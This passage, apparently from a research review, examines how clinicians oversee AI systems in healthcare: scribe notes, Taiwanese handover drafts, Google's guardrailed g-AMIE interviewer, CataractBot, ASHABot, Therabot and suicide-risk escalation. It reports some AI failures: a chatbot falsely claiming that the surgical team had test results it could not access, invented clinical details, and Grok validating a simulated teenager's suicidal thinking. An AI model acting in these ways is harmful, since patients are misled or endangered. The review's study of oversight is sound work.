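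Care homes have begun to use similar tools. Empower Lab's *AI Infrastructure for Person-Centered Dementia Care* describes a Dartmouth project with seven long-term care facilities in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The software captures interactions between staff and residents and writes summaries for later shifts and families. Staff reported finding information about residents faster and feeling more confident in their decisions. The project description does not cover how staff check the summaries. Checking could be particularly difficult in these homes because staff turnover is high, and new workers may not know residents well enough to notice errors.

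### What logs show about nurses in Taiwan

Software logs can show how long staff had a draft open and whether they changed it, which staff may not remember or admit in interviews. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, analysed such logs from three hospitals in Taiwan, where nurses prepare a document about each patient for the next shift. The model drafts these documents from the hospital's records, not from recordings, so nurses can check them against a written source.

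When a nurse selects a patient, the system retrieves test results, scan reports and other data, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the sections of the document. The nurse edits the draft and clicks "Confirm". In September 2024, before the hospitals introduced the model, nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per patient, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December, they took an average of 1.2 to 2.5 minutes, including the model's drafting time. Senior nurses had estimated that the old method took about five minutes per patient, which is longer than the logged times.

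Over the whole period, the nurses edited about 73% of some 327,000 drafts, and the rate ranged from 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, shift and month. This is much more active oversight than signing drafts unread. But as with drafted replies to patients, the edit rate does not show how many errors staff caught, because Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits or establish which drafts contained errors.

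Some of the data also look unreliable. One hospital has exactly the same number of edited documents in October and November for each of its three shifts, although the total number of documents changed. The nurses' reviewing time is about 87% of the total time in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests someone calculated it from the total instead of measuring it. The total times are more useful, but the comparison relies on a single month before the change.

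The new system also changed what nurses had to check. They used to write their own recommendations in a blank field, but Gemini now drafts them. A nurse can compare a blood test result with the record in seconds, but has to think about the patient to judge a recommendation.

During testing, the hospitals' model sometimes made up an average body temperature. The developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to confirm each document, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the measured values directly. This is better than asking nurses to check numbers that the software could copy.

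### Links, automated checks and fewer errors in the draft

A scribe can link each sentence in the note to the part of the recording that supports it. A clinician who doubts a dose can then listen to a few seconds of audio instead of searching the whole consultation. An invented examination should have no passage to link to, so a missing link would be a warning. However, a link can point to a misleading passage. In the three-scribe audit, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and notes from two products recorded the splint as treatment given. Someone who played only the first few words would hear apparent support for the error.

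Atiku and colleagues argue that source links help only reviewers who have the expertise, time and authority to act on them. Links also don't show what the note leaves out. A scribe could highlight the parts of the transcript that the note does not use, but most of the highlighted text would probably be irrelevant, because an average consultation has 110 sentences and the note has 29.

Clinicians with little time could focus on the parts of a note where serious errors tend to occur. Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and medication, whether an examination really took place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis given to the patient, and plans recorded as completed. The list is short enough to use after every consultation, but it is based on only three products, and clinicians who follow it may read the rest of the note less carefully.

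Automated fact-checking can do some of the checking. Fox and colleagues report that an AI checker tested by Chung and colleagues (2026) agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The checker compared each statement with the patient's record. At that rate, a summary with 30 statements would still produce about two disagreements. The method is less suitable for a scribe's note, because the existing record cannot confirm a symptom that the patient first mentioned at that visit, and the checker needs the transcript to confirm it.

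Even with the transcript, a checker of this kind verifies what a note contains but not what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested this in their companion paper with 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound version and one with a single planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, AI checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the versions apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the question did not make them useful for finding omissions.

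Performance improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This turns a vague question about what is missing into a series of specific ones, such as whether the note mentions the penicillin allergy. The researchers tested a version that made the list and the checks in separate steps, and another that did everything in one prompt. The table shows what their results would mean for 1,000 notes if 154 of them contained an omission, the rate in the audit:

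| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Sound notes that it flags | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 38 of 154 | 23 of 846 | 62% |
| One prompt | 57 of 154 | 52 of 846 | 52% |

Both methods would miss most of the notes with omissions, although the single prompt caught 59% of the omissions that mattered most clinically. The separate steps have the advantage of naming the missing fact, so the clinician can check it immediately. Neither method reliably caught an omission if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The settings from the test did not carry over to real scribes' notes, so a hospital would have to adjust them using its own documents.

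Preventing errors in the draft may be more effective than catching them afterwards. Asgari and colleagues changed their model's instructions, telling it to use precise wording and to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked certain information. Across 25 notes, omissions that could affect care fell from 24 to 10, and invented statements that could affect care fell from four to one. When the model had to list the facts before writing the note, serious omissions rose from 24 to 47. A step that helps with checking notes can therefore make drafting worse, at least with the models used in that study.

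Preston and colleagues question whether a scribe needs to write the whole note, and suggest that clinicians could keep writing the most important judgements themselves. The clinician who made the diagnosis would then also write it down, but the scribe would save less time.

A scribe could also show a clarification prompt when an important answer is inaudible. In the consultation about chest pain, it could have flagged the reply about allergies. If the prompt appeared before the visit ended, the clinician could ask the patient again.

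## An AI interview whose advice waits for a doctor's approval

g-AMIE, a research system from Google, conducts a medical consultation itself by text chat, unlike an ambient scribe, which writes up a consultation that a clinician has led. AMIE stands for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, an earlier Google system that interviews patients and tells them what might be wrong. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because this version may ask questions but may not give individual medical advice. After the consultation, g-AMIE sends its proposed diagnosis and treatment plan to a primary care physician, who edits and approves them before the patient sees them.

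*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for separating history-taking from advice. Health systems generally require a licensed professional to take responsibility for a diagnosis or treatment plan. A doctor can also approve advice at any convenient time, whereas supervising a live conversation requires being present throughout. This is a form of review before release, except that the model's questions reach the patient without any human check.

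### What counts as individual advice

The rule covers any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and any recommendation tailored to the patient's needs. Recommendations include treatment, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes.

In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 conversations with the earlier AMIE and agreed 80% of the time. In the later experiment, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A nurse practitioner working under the same rule explained the term "complete mole", a type of abnormal pregnancy, to a patient who had already received that result. Raters did not class either reply as definite advice, though each concerned the patient's own condition.

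The rule is also awkward in an emergency, because telling a patient to go to hospital is a tailored recommendation too.

### From the interview to the approved message

g-AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and divides the work among three agents, each with its own instructions. The interviewing agent starts with a broad history of the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medication and family. Before each question it updates a summary of what the patient has said. Once it has enough information for an initial list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it switches to questions that help to tell those diagnoses apart. It finishes by summarising the case, asking the patient to correct or add to the summary, and explaining that a doctor will review the conversation.

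This final step mattered in a test case with an actor playing Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby. None of its earlier questions had brought this out. An open question can recover a missing fact, but only if the patient realises the fact is worth mentioning.

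A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. Its instructions contain the definition of individual advice and 11 labelled examples. If the agent detects such advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients press for answers, and a model tuned to be helpful may give them. When Amy asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that she would receive instructions by email after a doctor's review.

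The guardrail agent was right on 96% of the turns that the students had labelled. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one turn in about 41% of conversations with 13 turns, the average in that set (1 − 0.96¹³). Some of those errors would do no harm, such as rewording a reply that contained no advice, but the accuracy figure does not separate them from missed advice.

The third agent writes the medical note in stages. It first records what the patient reported and any measurements, such as a temperature taken at home. It then uses this record and the transcript to write a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Last, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language. This order encourages the model to base its diagnosis on the recorded facts, but an early mistake can also affect the later stages. In one case, the agent left out the patient's pain in the upper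 right abdomen, then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely, although such pain is a typical symptom.

The physician works on a review screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can check doubtful statements in the note against the transcript, edit the note and the draft, and then send either the message or a standard one asking for a further consultation. But the physician has never met the patient, and neither the transcript nor the note contains the facts that the model failed to ask about.

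In Amy's case, the message recommended an urgent endoscopy and a drug to reduce stomach acid. The physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned before anyone had seen her. This was probably the most urgent advice in the message, yet a real patient would have received it only after a physician had opened the case. The message did not tell her to stop taking ibuprofen, which she had mentioned and which can cause ulcers, and the physician did not add this advice.

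### An experiment with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. Actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients under varying degrees of medical supervision. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice, then write a note and a draft message.

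Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases on the screen. A separate group of 19 physicians then rated the interviews, the notes and the reviewers' decisions, while the actors rated how the interviewer had treated them. A program based on Gemini compared the diagnoses with the answer key. None of the reviewers or raters was told who had conducted each interview, although g-AMIE's much longer notes may have revealed this.

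| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs that the interviewer covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's decision rated appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
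| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated poor or very poor | 20.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE may have broken the rule in six of its 60 interviews, but the raters found no definite breach. They found definite breaches in 15% of the early-career physicians' interviews and 5% of those by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test before the reviewer had approved it. Only one rater judged each case, which matters when the definition leaves so much room for disagreement. The experiment also tested the interviewer and the guardrail agent together, so it does not show how many breaches the guardrail agent prevented.

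The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence that g-AMIE is better at the job. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think. Here they had to keep their opinions to themselves, communicate only by typing, and follow a procedure they hadn't been trained in. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, write that the experiment probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly, and that readers should not conclude that g-AMIE is better than they are. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, but they had more experience on average and may have been more used to this style of interview.

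### How the physicians' edits changed the result

Comparing each g-AMIE draft with its edited version does not depend on how well the other clinicians coped with the restriction. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' diagnoses in ten.

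Part of this pattern may be statistical. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression towards the mean as one explanation, and a draft that starts near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise. The pattern also fits the residual-error formula, under which review helps less as drafts improve. Results for treatment plans were more mixed, with edits generally worsening g-AMIE's choice of tests but improving its follow-up recommendations.

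The raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases. In 26 others, the reviewer either failed to make a necessary edit to the message or edited a message that should have gone out as written. In the remaining four, the interview had not gathered enough information, and the reviewer should have asked for another consultation.

A case was rated "poor" if it contained at least one clinically significant error and the reviewer failed to correct it, made the wrong decision, or both. Twelve of g-AMIE's 60 cases were rated poor, so they still had a serious problem after review. A case was rated "fair" if the reviewer corrected the error and made the right decision. If the favourable ratings in the table cover "good" and "excellent", seven cases were fair, so the reviewers dealt properly with about 37% of the 19 cases that contained a serious error. The figures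 for the human groups were 46% (early-career physicians) and 56% (nurse practitioners and physician assistants), but all three percentages are based on small numbers. The 37% is close to the one third of faulty drafts that physicians corrected in Biro and colleagues' simulation of patient messages.

The reviewers were better at removing invented statements. These appeared in g-AMIE's notes at a rate of 12.5%, about as often as the clinicians misremembered facts. The reviewers consistently corrected them, probably helped by the transcript on the screen.

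Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician in an earlier AMIE study. The reviewers asked for a second conversation with the patient in a quarter of the 60 cases, and if each took as long as a full text consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%. Consulting by typing is also slow, so the result does not show that g-AMIE would save time compared with an ordinary appointment.

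In interviews afterwards, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They also wanted to be able to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care, rather than only send the message or ask for a follow-up. Vedadi and colleagues expect that training and a more realistic setting would improve the results. That is plausible, but they have not yet tested it.

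### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

AMIE's first study with real patients in a clinic used a different form of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. This version ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models and did not have g-AMIE's restriction. At the end of the chat, it listed conditions the patient might have, as possibilities to discuss with their doctor, and suggested next steps if asked.

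No doctor approved this information in advance. Instead, a physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen, with the camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
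- a request from the patient to end the session

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient to address their concerns and correct any errors. The researchers tried the procedure on ten patients, paused to review all the data, and continued without changes.

The supervisors never used the stopping rules, but they made comments to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The physicians reviewing g-AMIE's drafts also often added advice about emergencies.

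Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two people still revealed during the chat that they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem instead of the one they had booked for, and they left the study. A clinic therefore could not rely on the stated reason for an appointment to keep such cases away from the model. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

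The rules were designed to catch visible danger during the conversation, when a wrong diagnosis may not look dangerous. Three physicians later established each patient's final diagnosis from eight weeks of medical records. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and ranked it first for 55. The other ten patients had read a list without the right diagnosis, and none of their conversations had triggered a stop. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations but did not indicate whether the diagnosis was correct. This is a concern for g-AMIE too, because its interviewer stops testing possible diagnoses once its confidence is high.

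The study could not measure how well the supervisors detected problems, because the researchers planted no errors. It also had no comparison group, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. The results therefore do not show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without AMIE. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this study and the g-AMIE experiment.

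Live supervision occupied one doctor for the whole chat, and the patient still saw another doctor at the appointment. It also required a laptop or desktop computer for screen sharing, which excluded people who had only a phone. The approach suits a first trial, but a clinic could hardly use it to save doctors' time. g-AMIE's later review would take less of that time, but the Boston results are not evidence that it works, because in those conversations a doctor was ready to step in and corrected mistakes straight afterwards.

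The appointment gave the doctor another chance to correct AMIE. Research staff emailed the doctor the transcript and summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they reported that they had not had a chance to read either one before seeing the patient.

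## Chatbots whose answers health staff check and correct

In the Boston clinic, a doctor had to watch every conversation with AMIE, and g-AMIE's patients had to wait for a doctor to approve its advice. A health service can avoid both by using review after release, in which a chatbot answers at once and staff check the answer later.

Health staff check and correct the answers CataractBot gives to questions about eye surgery. Researchers tested the therapy chatbot Therabot under a similar arrangement. ASHABot, built for community health workers in India, sends staff only the questions it cannot answer.

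### What CataractBot's users see

CataractBot runs on WhatsApp at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India. Its users are patients having cataract surgery and their attendants, who are often relatives. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot's design and a pilot with 49 users.

The software searches a knowledge base of documents that hospital staff have assembled, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the three most relevant passages. If the passages do not contain the answer, GPT-4 replies "I don't know". The reply appears after about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that no expert has checked it.

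The patient's surgeon then receives the question and the reply, and marks whether the reply is accurate and complete. Questions about matters such as scheduling and insurance go to a patient coordinator instead. If the expert approves the reply, the question mark becomes a green tick and the user gets a notification. If not, the user sees a red cross and a message to wait for a correction. The expert types a rough correction, GPT-4 combines it with the original reply, and the user receives the new version with a green tick.

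The expert never sees this final version, which saves time but means the green tick marks wording no one has read. The researchers later checked 60 corrections and found that GPT-4 had incorporated all of them properly.

If the expert doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second expert. After six hours both receive a reminder, and lists of overdue questions go out at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. Meanwhile, the user can read the unchecked reply.

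The team considered withholding replies until an expert had approved them, as g-AMIE does. Hospital staff feared that patients would phone repeatedly or search online instead of waiting. Ramjee and colleagues suggest that approving replies in advance may suit riskier subjects such as cancer treatment.

### What the experts checked and corrected

Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues followed 318 chatbot users for 24 weeks (*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, 2024). The users sent 1,992 messages, of which 1,797 were medical or logistical questions. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the chatbot's answers. The counts below come from the journal version, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025).

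| Expert's verdict | Medical replies | Logistical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 1,065 (84.0%) | 282 (53.3%) |
| Not accurate or not complete | 195 (15.4%) | 124 (23.4%) |
| No verdict | 8 (0.6%) | 123 (23.3%) |
| Total | 1,268 | 529 |

Verification took 160 minutes on average. About half of the medical questions and 69% of the logistical ones went to the second expert. Once experts rejected a reply, they usually corrected it within about two minutes, so most of the delay came before anyone looked at it. In 18 cases they rejected a reply but never corrected it.

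The verdicts are an imperfect measure of accuracy. Experts marked 48 of the "I don't know" replies as accurate and complete, perhaps because the chatbot could not have known the answer or because they tapped the button without much thought. Excluding the "I don't know" replies, experts rejected 112 of the 1,145 medical answers they checked, or about one in ten. Users had already been able to read these for more than two and a half hours on average.

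Most of the rejected medical replies were incomplete. About two thirds of the corrections added information, while 7.8% changed a fact, often because the doctor preferred different advice. The researchers found only five replies with invented content. In one, a patient typed "Reports?" and CataractBot replied that the surgical team already had the test results, although it had no access to patient records.

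Experts neglected logistical questions partly because so many arrived the day before surgery, often from users repeatedly asking when to come in. Correcting these replies also brought the experts no lasting benefit, since one patient's operation time can't be used to answer the next patient. A link to the hospital's appointment system would probably help more than further reminders to the coordinators.

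In about 9% of the corrections, experts asked the user for missing information, such as a patient number. CataractBot could not connect the user's answer to these clarification prompts with the original question, and it often replied "I don't know" again after the user had supplied the information.

### How a correction reaches the next patient

Every evening a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions with their corrected answers. The surgeon decides which ones would apply to other patients and edits them where necessary. At 3 am the software adds the selected ones to a document in the knowledge base that GPT-4 is instructed to favour. The next patient who asks a similar question should get the corrected answer, although GPT-4 itself has not changed.

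Experts approved 65.6% of replies in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing knowledge base, which is plausible because the share of "I don't know" replies also fell, by 7.8 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group, and the experts may have become more lenient or the questions easier.

The same process can spread a mistake, because an error in the knowledge base can mislead everyone who asks, not just the one patient who would receive a doctor's message. Ramjee and colleagues report that during the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and CataractBot gave it to three users before anyone fixed it.

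Doctors also disagreed. One approved the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the knowledge base. CataractBot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own practice. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a separate section of the knowledge base for each doctor. This would stop the repeated corrections, but patients of different surgeons would get different advice.

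### How eye doctors edit a model's answers

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of correction more closely. Nine eye surgeons from two other branches of the hospital answered 144 questions from CataractBot's users. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told GPT-4o what to change.

The surgeons changed 24% of the drafts when they edited the text themselves and 35% when they gave instructions. The researchers sorted the changes into four kinds:

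| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 63 | Removing a closing line that tells the patient to consult a doctor |
| Addition | 43 | Advising the patient to avoid sunlight and dust |
| Correction | 27 | Shortening the fast before surgery from six hours to two |
| Rewording | 9 | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |

Many edits adapted general advice to Indian practice. The six-hour fast, for example, suits a general anaesthetic, but these surgeons normally use a local one. The researchers had not told GPT-4o that the patients were in India, so better instructions could prevent some of these errors.

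Surgeons took an average of 28 seconds per answer when they edited drafts directly and 52 seconds when they wrote from scratch. But the drafts they changed took 50 seconds, so nearly all the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. Instructing the model to make the changes took longer, at 85 seconds per changed draft, and GPT-4o sometimes deleted the wrong sentence.

Other surgeons from the study rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated 14 of the handwritten answers as harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones and five of those revised by instruction. The handwritten answers averaged only 90 characters, so they may have left out important warnings. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the study does not show what share of mistakes the surgeons caught.

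One surgeon kept a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair, although he would have said two weeks, explaining that it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias. The case is mild, since surgeons at the same hospital give different advice about hair washing, but the same tolerance would be more worrying if doctors applied it to advice about medication.

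Sharma and colleagues also suggest that nurse educators or patient counsellors check most answers and pass the risky or unclear ones to a doctor. CataractBot's doctors were already doing something similar, and sent about 100 questions to the coordinators. The researchers reviewed a sample of 60 redirected questions and judged that the software had sorted every one correctly. The doctors had simply passed on easy medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery.

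No one has tested a formal version of this system. It would save doctors' time, but it relies on the junior reviewer to recognise a dangerous answer. A counsellor who doesn't know that a drug is unsafe for a patient would approve the answer instead of escalating it. Fixed rules that send every question about medication or sudden loss of vision to a doctor would reduce that risk.

### Questions that go to several nurse-midwives

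ASHABot answers questions about subjects such as pregnancy, vaccination and contraception for India's accredited social health activists (ASHAs), community health workers who start with three to four weeks of training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a 107-day test in Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training.

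GPT-4 answers from government handbooks and other approved documents. If it finds no answer, the software forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three have answered, GPT-4 combines the relevant parts of their replies. If they disagree, the combined answer follows the majority. If they tie or too few reply, the software asks more. The community worker receives the combined answer, and doctors on the research team decide what to add to the knowledge base.

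Asking several people makes sense when no single reviewer has a doctor's training, but in practice the system rarely produced an answer:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from the community workers | 1,612 |
| Questions that ASHABot could not answer | 264 |
| Requests sent to the nurse-midwives | 6,915 |
| Requests they agreed to answer | 1,491 |
| Questions that received a combined answer | 19 |

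Only 7% of the forwarded questions received a combined answer, and each combined answer took about 364 requests. A nurse-midwife took 31 hours on average to reply, and the combined answer arrived after 59 hours. By then the community worker had usually found the information elsewhere. Questions received an average of 2.28 replies, short of the three required. Accepting two would have released more answers, but two people who disagree cannot form a majority.

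Each nurse-midwife received 461 requests, or more than four a day, without extra pay. Some found the questions too basic. Others ignored questions they could not answer because they feared that admitting ignorance would damage their reputation. Many questions also lacked essential facts, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and ASHABot gave the nurse-midwives no way to ask. ASHABot could have spared them some of this work by prompting the community worker to clarify the question before forwarding it.

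ASHABot answered the other 1,348 clinical questions itself, and the nurse-midwives did not check those answers. The research team and its local partner monitored the exchanges, but the design assigned no health worker to approve the answers. In earlier testing, field workers judged nine of 299 answers (3%) inaccurate, and one of two doctors who reviewed samples gave an accuracy score of 85%. If between 3% and 15% of the 1,348 answers were wrong, the community workers received roughly 40 to 200 inaccurate answers.

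The health workers were unlikely to catch many of ASHABot's wrong answers themselves. The researchers had warned them that it could be wrong, and at first they compared its answers with handbooks or asked a supervisor. As the answers kept proving correct, they checked less often. Some said they would believe ASHABot over their nurse-midwife, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. One worker, though, rejected its correct advice about when to take iron tablets.

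Private access to a chatbot may also prevent supervisors from learning about mistakes. One worker who had given two babies each other's vaccines asked ASHABot what to do. She was relieved when it told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She said she would otherwise have returned repeatedly to the children's homes to make sure they were well. The advice may have been sound, but nobody had checked it before she relied on it instead of making those visits.

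### Therabot's trial with staff watching

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, sent its messages immediately, and staff read them afterwards. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published a trial of it in *NEJM AI* in 2025, which CTBH summarises in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The trial enrolled 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 of them used Therabot. The others were on a waiting list.

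Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image, according to Gadget Review's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*. Users improved more than the waiting-list group did. They also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

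Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. The 28 interventions amount to about one for every four of the 106 users, although some users may have needed more than one.

The 13 corrections cover only the problems that staff noticed, so they do not give Therabot's error rate. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it receive neither treatment nor attention. Most importantly for oversight, everyone who used Therabot did so under staff supervision, so the trial provides no evidence that the chatbot would be as safe without it.

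### What happens after a suicide-risk alert

Escalating a suicide risk involves detecting it, giving the person a way to get help immediately, and putting them in touch with a human. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this worked for Sona, a wellbeing chatbot, in two groups of US adults.

To detect risk, Sona's app used a fixed questionnaire that asked how often the person had thought about being better off dead or hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" triggered an alert. For the second group, Claude Opus 4.7 also read the transcript after each conversation and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm.

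When a person gave a worrying answer on a questionnaire, they immediately saw a message with the number of the 988 crisis line and a notice that a team member would be in touch. The software also alerted a group of clinicians. One of them claimed the case with an emoji, so that two people would not call at once, then phoned the person and asked about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the person was currently having suicidal thoughts, the clinician tried to keep them on the line while a colleague contacted the person's emergency contact, where appropriate. The team could also arrange transport to hospital or request a welfare check.

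| Result | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Average time before a clinician tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The response was fast, but clinicians never reached most of the people concerned. They emailed crisis information and called up to three more times over the next three days. Text messages, which the team introduced for the second group, may have helped raise the contact rate. But staffing also increased, from weekday business hours to 24 hours a day on five days a week, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

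The average of 11.5 minutes is counted from detection, and Claude read each transcript only after the conversation ended, so someone who mentioned suicide early in a long chat would have waited longer for a clinician. Sona, the chatbot, had instructions to respond to such statements during the chat and was the only immediate protection. The study's outcomes did not include how many people at risk were missed by both detection methods.

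### Public chatbots without assigned staff

Most people who confide in a chatbot use one that no clinicians monitor. The software can detect a risk and display a crisis number, but the user has to call it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots in conversations with simulated adolescents and sets out what clinicians expect of a safe response, including questions about immediate safety, intent, access to means, recent injuries and available support.

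*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review updated in 2026, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response to suicide risk. Models' assessments generally matched those of experts when the risk was very low or very high, but the models could not reliably distinguish the levels in between. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* found that most of the chatbots it tested rarely gave crisis contacts unless the user asked. Two responded to suicidal thoughts by suggesting a paid upgrade.

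Newer models do better, at least early in a conversation. In examples from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked a simulated teenager directly about her safety as soon as she disclosed her distress. But by turn 20 of one conversation, Grok 4.3 validated the girl's suicidal thinking in the same reply that gave her crisis numbers, so a check that looks only for a crisis number would count the reply as safe.

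Protection also depends on how people reach the model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each through the company's own app and 100 times each through the interface developers use to build products. The models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the developer interface. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

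The researchers also counted a referral to a crisis line as a direct answer when someone asked for help with suicidal thoughts, so a direct answer is not always harmful. The results for the most dangerous questions are easier to interpret, and they suggest that a small company building a therapy app on a well-known model cannot assume its app will inherit the safeguards of the model's own app. The researchers sent single questions with no added instructions, so a carefully designed app could do better than the developer figures.

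### Harm before the check and the limits of staffing

Checking an answer after it is sent is safe only if the check usually comes before the harm. Much of CataractBot's advice concerns the coming days, so a correction within three hours will often arrive in time. But one attendant pointed out that a patient may need eye drops every two hours, and an answer that takes longer than that is useless. In a suicidal crisis, a harmful message could do harm within minutes. The rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss therefore favours immediate escalation in a crisis, even if it causes many false alarms.

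CataractBot's workload looks manageable. The deployment produced about 6.6 answers to check for each patient and attendant pair. Sankara performs more than 50 cataract operations a day, so if every pair asked as many questions, staff would have about 330 answers to check daily. One doctor estimated that each check took 15 to 20 seconds, so the total would be less than two hours a day, shared among the staff. Corrections would add to this, but the knowledge base should reduce them over time. It is harder to have someone available when questions arrive, because surgeons rarely look at their phones on operating days.

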